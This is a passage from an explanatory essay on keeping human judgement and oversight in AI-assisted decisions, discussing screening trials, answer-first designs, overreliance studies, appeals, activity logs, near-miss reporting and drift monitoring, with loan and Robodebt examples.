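Programmes in other countries have also reported finding more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that the rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI. These studies did not assign women at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain. Another Swedish study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided automation bias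 by hiding the AI's result from both radiologists. The AI acted as an independent third reader, and a high score sent the images to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement, but both must still read every woman's images.

### Answering first and other prompts to think

Once a case reaches a person, the system can ask for their answer before showing its own. This gives them a chance to form an independent opinion and leaves a record of it. This approach also seemed to make mock jurors more lenient towards a radiologist.

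But it doesn't make people good at using the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done much better by copying it.

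People who answer before seeing the AI's prediction may also become too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So answering first is most useful where relying too much on the AI does more harm than relying on it too little, for example when a model misses cancers that a radiologist would have found.

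In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think about an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

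People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and a company that wants people to like its software may well remove them. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't, so they may do least for the people who most need help. A 30-second wait on each of 400 loan applications would take up three hours and 20 minutes of an officer's day. It makes more sense to use these designs only for cases that are both uncertain and important.

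### Correcting a wrong decision

Some wrong predictions will get past both the model and the reviewer. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft list 18 recommendations for designers, including five for when the system is wrong. Users should be able to easily call on the system, dismiss it, and correct its mistakes. The system should ask or do less when it is unsure what the user wants, and it should explain its actions.

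Other items on the list help to prevent errors or limit the damage. Designers should make clear how often the system makes mistakes, change it cautiously and tell users when it changes. Users need to know about changes because an officer who has learned where a credit model goes wrong may have to relearn this after an update.

Amershi and colleagues had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The designers could understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of software, but the study didn't show that following them leads to fewer or less harmful errors. The guidelines also suit some products better than others. Letting people dismiss a bad result with a click, for example, works for film recommendations but not for refused applications.

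In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even by a small amount. Their forecasts were also more accurate, because they stayed closer to the model's. A bank could therefore let officers make small changes to a score on their own authority but require a verifiable reason for larger ones. A tight limit on changes would be dangerous in a "broken leg" case, though, where the right correction is very large.

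An override happens before the bank acts, while undo and appeal come afterwards. Shneiderman's principle of small, reversible steps helps here, and so does waiting. An agency that has calculated a debt could wait to collect it until the person has had time to object and, if she appeals, until someone has heard the appeal. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the government collected hundreds of millions of dollars that it later had to refund. Waiting costs money when the debt is real, but the agency can usually recover that money.

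Successful appeals can also reveal errors in cases where nobody appealed. If an applicant shows that the model misread her payslip, the bank should look for the same mistake in similar files. It shouldn't use the number of successful appeals to estimate how often the model is wrong, because many people never appeal.

### Flight recorders and near misses

An organisation needs to know what happened if it is to learn from errors. In Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman proposes that many AI systems keep activity logs, like the flight data recorders that investigators use after a plane crash. For a loan decision, a useful log would include the data the model received, the version of the model, its prediction and confidence, what the officer saw, her first and final answers, and whether the borrower repaid.

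Logs can also help undo damage. Shneiderman gives the example of "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate records of the trades. But detailed logs contain sensitive information about applicants, and managers can use them to watch their staff closely. The bank therefore has to restrict who can read the logs while still letting applicants who appeal see their own records.

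Shneiderman also wants organisations to report near misses. For example, an officer might notice that a model has read an income of £3,200 as £32,000 and correct it before the bank pays out the loan. Nobody would lose money, but the same fault may have affected other loans. American aviation has a confidential scheme for such reports, which gives some protection from penalties to people who report their own unintentional mistakes. Without such protection, an officer may correct the figure and say nothing. For AI, Shneiderman points to the Partnership on AI's incident database, which had more than 1,000 entries when he wrote in 2021.

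Reports can reveal a type of error, but they can't show how common it is, because people report only what they notice and choose to report. They are particularly poor at revealing gradual changes. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent test found poor performance that routine use had not exposed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

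Organisations therefore need to monitor their models for drift, a gradual form of distribution shift. A bank can compare new applicants' incomes, ages and debts with those of earlier applicants. This gives an early warning, but the bank has to check predictions against outcomes to know whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose it checks 200 predictions that the model made with 95% confidence. About 190 should be right. If only 178 are, the model is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would do this badly by chance less than one time in 1,000.

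The bank should choose those 200 at random from the cases the model decided alone. If it checks only cases that the system referred or that somebody complained about, it will miss the errors the model made confidently. The bank could also check its refusals by granting a small random sample of those loans anyway and accepting the cost of the extra defaults. A hospital couldn't withhold treatment at random for the same purpose, but it could ask a second doctor to examine some of the patients the model had cleared.

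Internal checks work only if managers act on the results, and the Post Office showed how long an organisation can ignore complaints. Shneiderman therefore recommends internal review boards, public reports of failures and independent oversight. Accounting firms could audit systems, and insurers would have a reason to ask about error rates because they pay for failures. He admires the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, and he likes the idea of a similar board for algorithms. But he thinks it is more realistic to give existing agencies more capacity to investigate serious failures in their own industries.

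The case for these proposals rests mainly on aviation's safety record, since no trial comparable to MASAI has tested them for AI. Flying has become much safer since airlines adopted flight recorders and incident reports, but better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. Aviation also differs from AI in that everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed, so investigators know which recorder to open. A wrongly refused loan looks the same in the bank's records as a correct refusal, so a log of it will help only if someone has a reason to check it.
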